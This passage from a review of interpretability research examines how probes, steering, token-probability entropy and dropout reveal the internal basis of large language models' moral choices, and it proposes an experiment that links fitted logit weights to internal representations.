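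Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, used probes to predict from a model's internal states how much its reasoning drew on each of five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about moral scenarios in four steps. At each step, another language model scored the reasoning by dividing 100 points among the theories. The probes' error in predicting these scores was 22.2% lower for Llama, and 16.8% lower for Qwen, than that of a baseline without access to the internal states.

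The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen, but many other layers were almost as good. Steering at the best layers had opposite effects in the two models. Qwen's answers were 2.8 percentage points more accurate when its reasoning kept to one theory than when it switched, and steering widened this gap to 4.0 points. In Llama, steering erased a 1.3-point gap. The steered models ran at a lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which may explain part of these changes.

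These probes concern how a model argues, which may not be what its choices depend on.

### Information that the answers misuse

A model can represent information internally but fail to use it properly in its answers. Laubrock tested this in six open-weight models, before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. In one task, the models judged negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Before post-training, a probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six models. But several models answered poorly, and one, Apertus, rated the false statements as more likely to be true than the true ones. Post-training largely corrected these answers, while the probes still separated the statements perfectly or almost perfectly.

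In another task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers were often close to chance or ranked the texts the wrong way round, and post-training made them worse on average. Laubrock traced this decline in two models by copying internal states between the versions before and after the first stage of post-training. At a middle layer, copying the states for the question that followed the text carried over the whole difference between the versions, while copying those for the text itself changed almost nothing.

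Training data can determine the direction of such errors. Laubrock fine-tuned one model with about 2,000 correctly labelled examples based on news articles. The model then judged other news almost perfectly but did worse than chance on chat messages, because the signs of AI authorship differed between the two kinds of text.

None of this involved moral dilemmas, but the same gap would affect what anyone can infer from a fitted weight. Suppose a network represents an age difference *y* as an internal quantity *z* = *ry*, and each unit of *z* adds *q* to the log-odds of choosing A. The logit recovers only the product:

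$$\beta_y=q\,r$$

A weight of 0.5 could come from a strong internal signal that affects the answer weakly, or from a weak signal that affects it strongly. Post-training could also reverse the sign of *q* without changing *r*. The fitted weight would then change sign even though the model represented age exactly as before.

### How close the choice was

Token scores show how near a model came to choosing the other option. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, measured this in 32 open-weight models, using 1,000 driverless-car scenarios for each of the nine Moral Machine factors. They began each reply with the word "Case", converted the token scores for "1" and "2" into probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, and calculated the entropy:

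$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when the two cases are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. A model that assigns one case a probability of 0.62 has an entropy of 0.96, and a model that assigns it 0.98 has an entropy of 0.14. At temperature zero, both models would answer with the more likely case, so their answers would not show this difference.

Confidence varied more between models than between moral factors. Most Gemma models were confident whatever the scenario, while Llama models tended to be less confident. Unlike people, most models were roughly as confident about whether the car should swerve as about saving more lives.

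A choice may have high entropy because strong considerations balance each other or because the model responds to none of them. Comparing scenarios helps to distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a model gives Case 1 a probability of 1 in half of the scenarios and 0 in the rest. Its average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while the average of its entropies is 0. This difference, called the mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on the scenario. It is 0 for a model that gives Case 1 a probability of 0.5 in every scenario.

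Kwon and colleagues also switched off a random 5% or 10% of the attention links while the models were answering, a technique called dropout. At 10%, the AMCEs of 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human ones. The researchers attribute this to lower overconfidence, but the average entropy within scenarios hardly changed. The entropy of the average probability rose instead, so the overall split between Case 1 and Case 2 became more even. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a weaker preference for one case number, since such a preference can distort AMCEs in scenarios of this type.

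### Why internal findings need interpretation

Outsiders cannot use probes or steering on closed models. Huang and colleagues, for example, could study GPT-5 only through its written reasoning. Only OpenAI can check the logit model and decision tree fitted to GPT-4 against the model's internal states, unless it releases the weights.

A probe also finds only what its maker trained it to find. A probe for age will give every state an age score, but it can't show that the model was really responding to vulnerability. A successful probe doesn't show that the network has done anything sophisticated with its input, either. In Laubrock's authorship task, classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better.

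Naming an internal pattern can also introduce errors. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined which internal features were most active when the model answered trolley problems. An AI system wrote the features' labels, so "ethics-related" was that system's description of a pattern. The study warns that a highly active feature may have little effect on the answer, and that a small share of activity in ethics-labelled features does not mean that ethics plays a small role.

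### An experiment to link the two levels

A direct test would be to fit a logit, change the model's internal representation of one attribute, and check whether that attribute's weight changes as predicted. The researcher would give an open-weight model a balanced set of dilemmas and fit the weights to its token probabilities. Suppose the weights are again 0.8 for each extra person and 0.5 for saving the younger group. The researcher would then find a direction *v* for age using a separate set of dilemma pairs that differ only in which group is younger.

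Ordinary steering would not work here, because it adds the same amount to the state in every dilemma. If *v* stands for "group A is younger", this would raise the log-odds of A by roughly the same amount each time, and the logit would absorb the change into its constant. The researcher needs to stretch or shrink the differences between dilemmas instead:

$$h'=h+(s-1)\,[v\cdot(h-m)]\,v$$

Here *m* is the average state and *v* has length 1. Setting *s* to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the differences along *v*, and 2 doubles them. If a share *p* of age's effect on the choice passes through this direction, and later layers respond roughly in proportion, the refitted weight should be:

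$$\beta_y(s)=\beta_y\,[(1-p)+s\,p]$$

If the weight on youth falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when *s* is 0, then *p* is 0.6, and the formula predicts a weight of 0.8 when *s* is 2. The weight on the number of people should stay at 0.8, so the value of youth would rise from 0.625 of a person to one person. The researcher should write down these predictions before running the second half of the experiment.

If every weight shrank in proportion, the intervention would only have made the choices noisier. Stretching random directions and the direction for number would show whether the effect is specific to age. If the weight on youth did not change, this would not prove the logit wrong, because the model might be using another representation of age. The same method could test a decision tree. If the tree splits on the traffic signal, removing the model's internal representation of the signal should make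 that split disappear.

Parts of this experiment have already been done. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted a utility to each task using the method from *Utility Engineering*. A probe of the model's internal states predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers then added the probe's direction to the internal states at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. The model chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the intervention. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

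The direction seems to reflect how much the model favours a task, not just the task's topic. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones, while a probe of a separate system that only encodes text did not. This is good evidence that a fitted utility can have a counterpart inside a language model. But Gilg and colleagues gave each task a single utility, so their experiment had no attribute weights to refit.

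*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) refitted a choice model after an internal change, estimating small models' attitudes to risk and loss with and without steering towards fear. But fear is a general condition, not an attribute of the options. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) comes closer to moral attributes by measuring how much a change in context shifts the probability of breaking a moral rule, and it uses steering to control that sensitivity. In a logit, this sensitivity would appear as the weight on the context.
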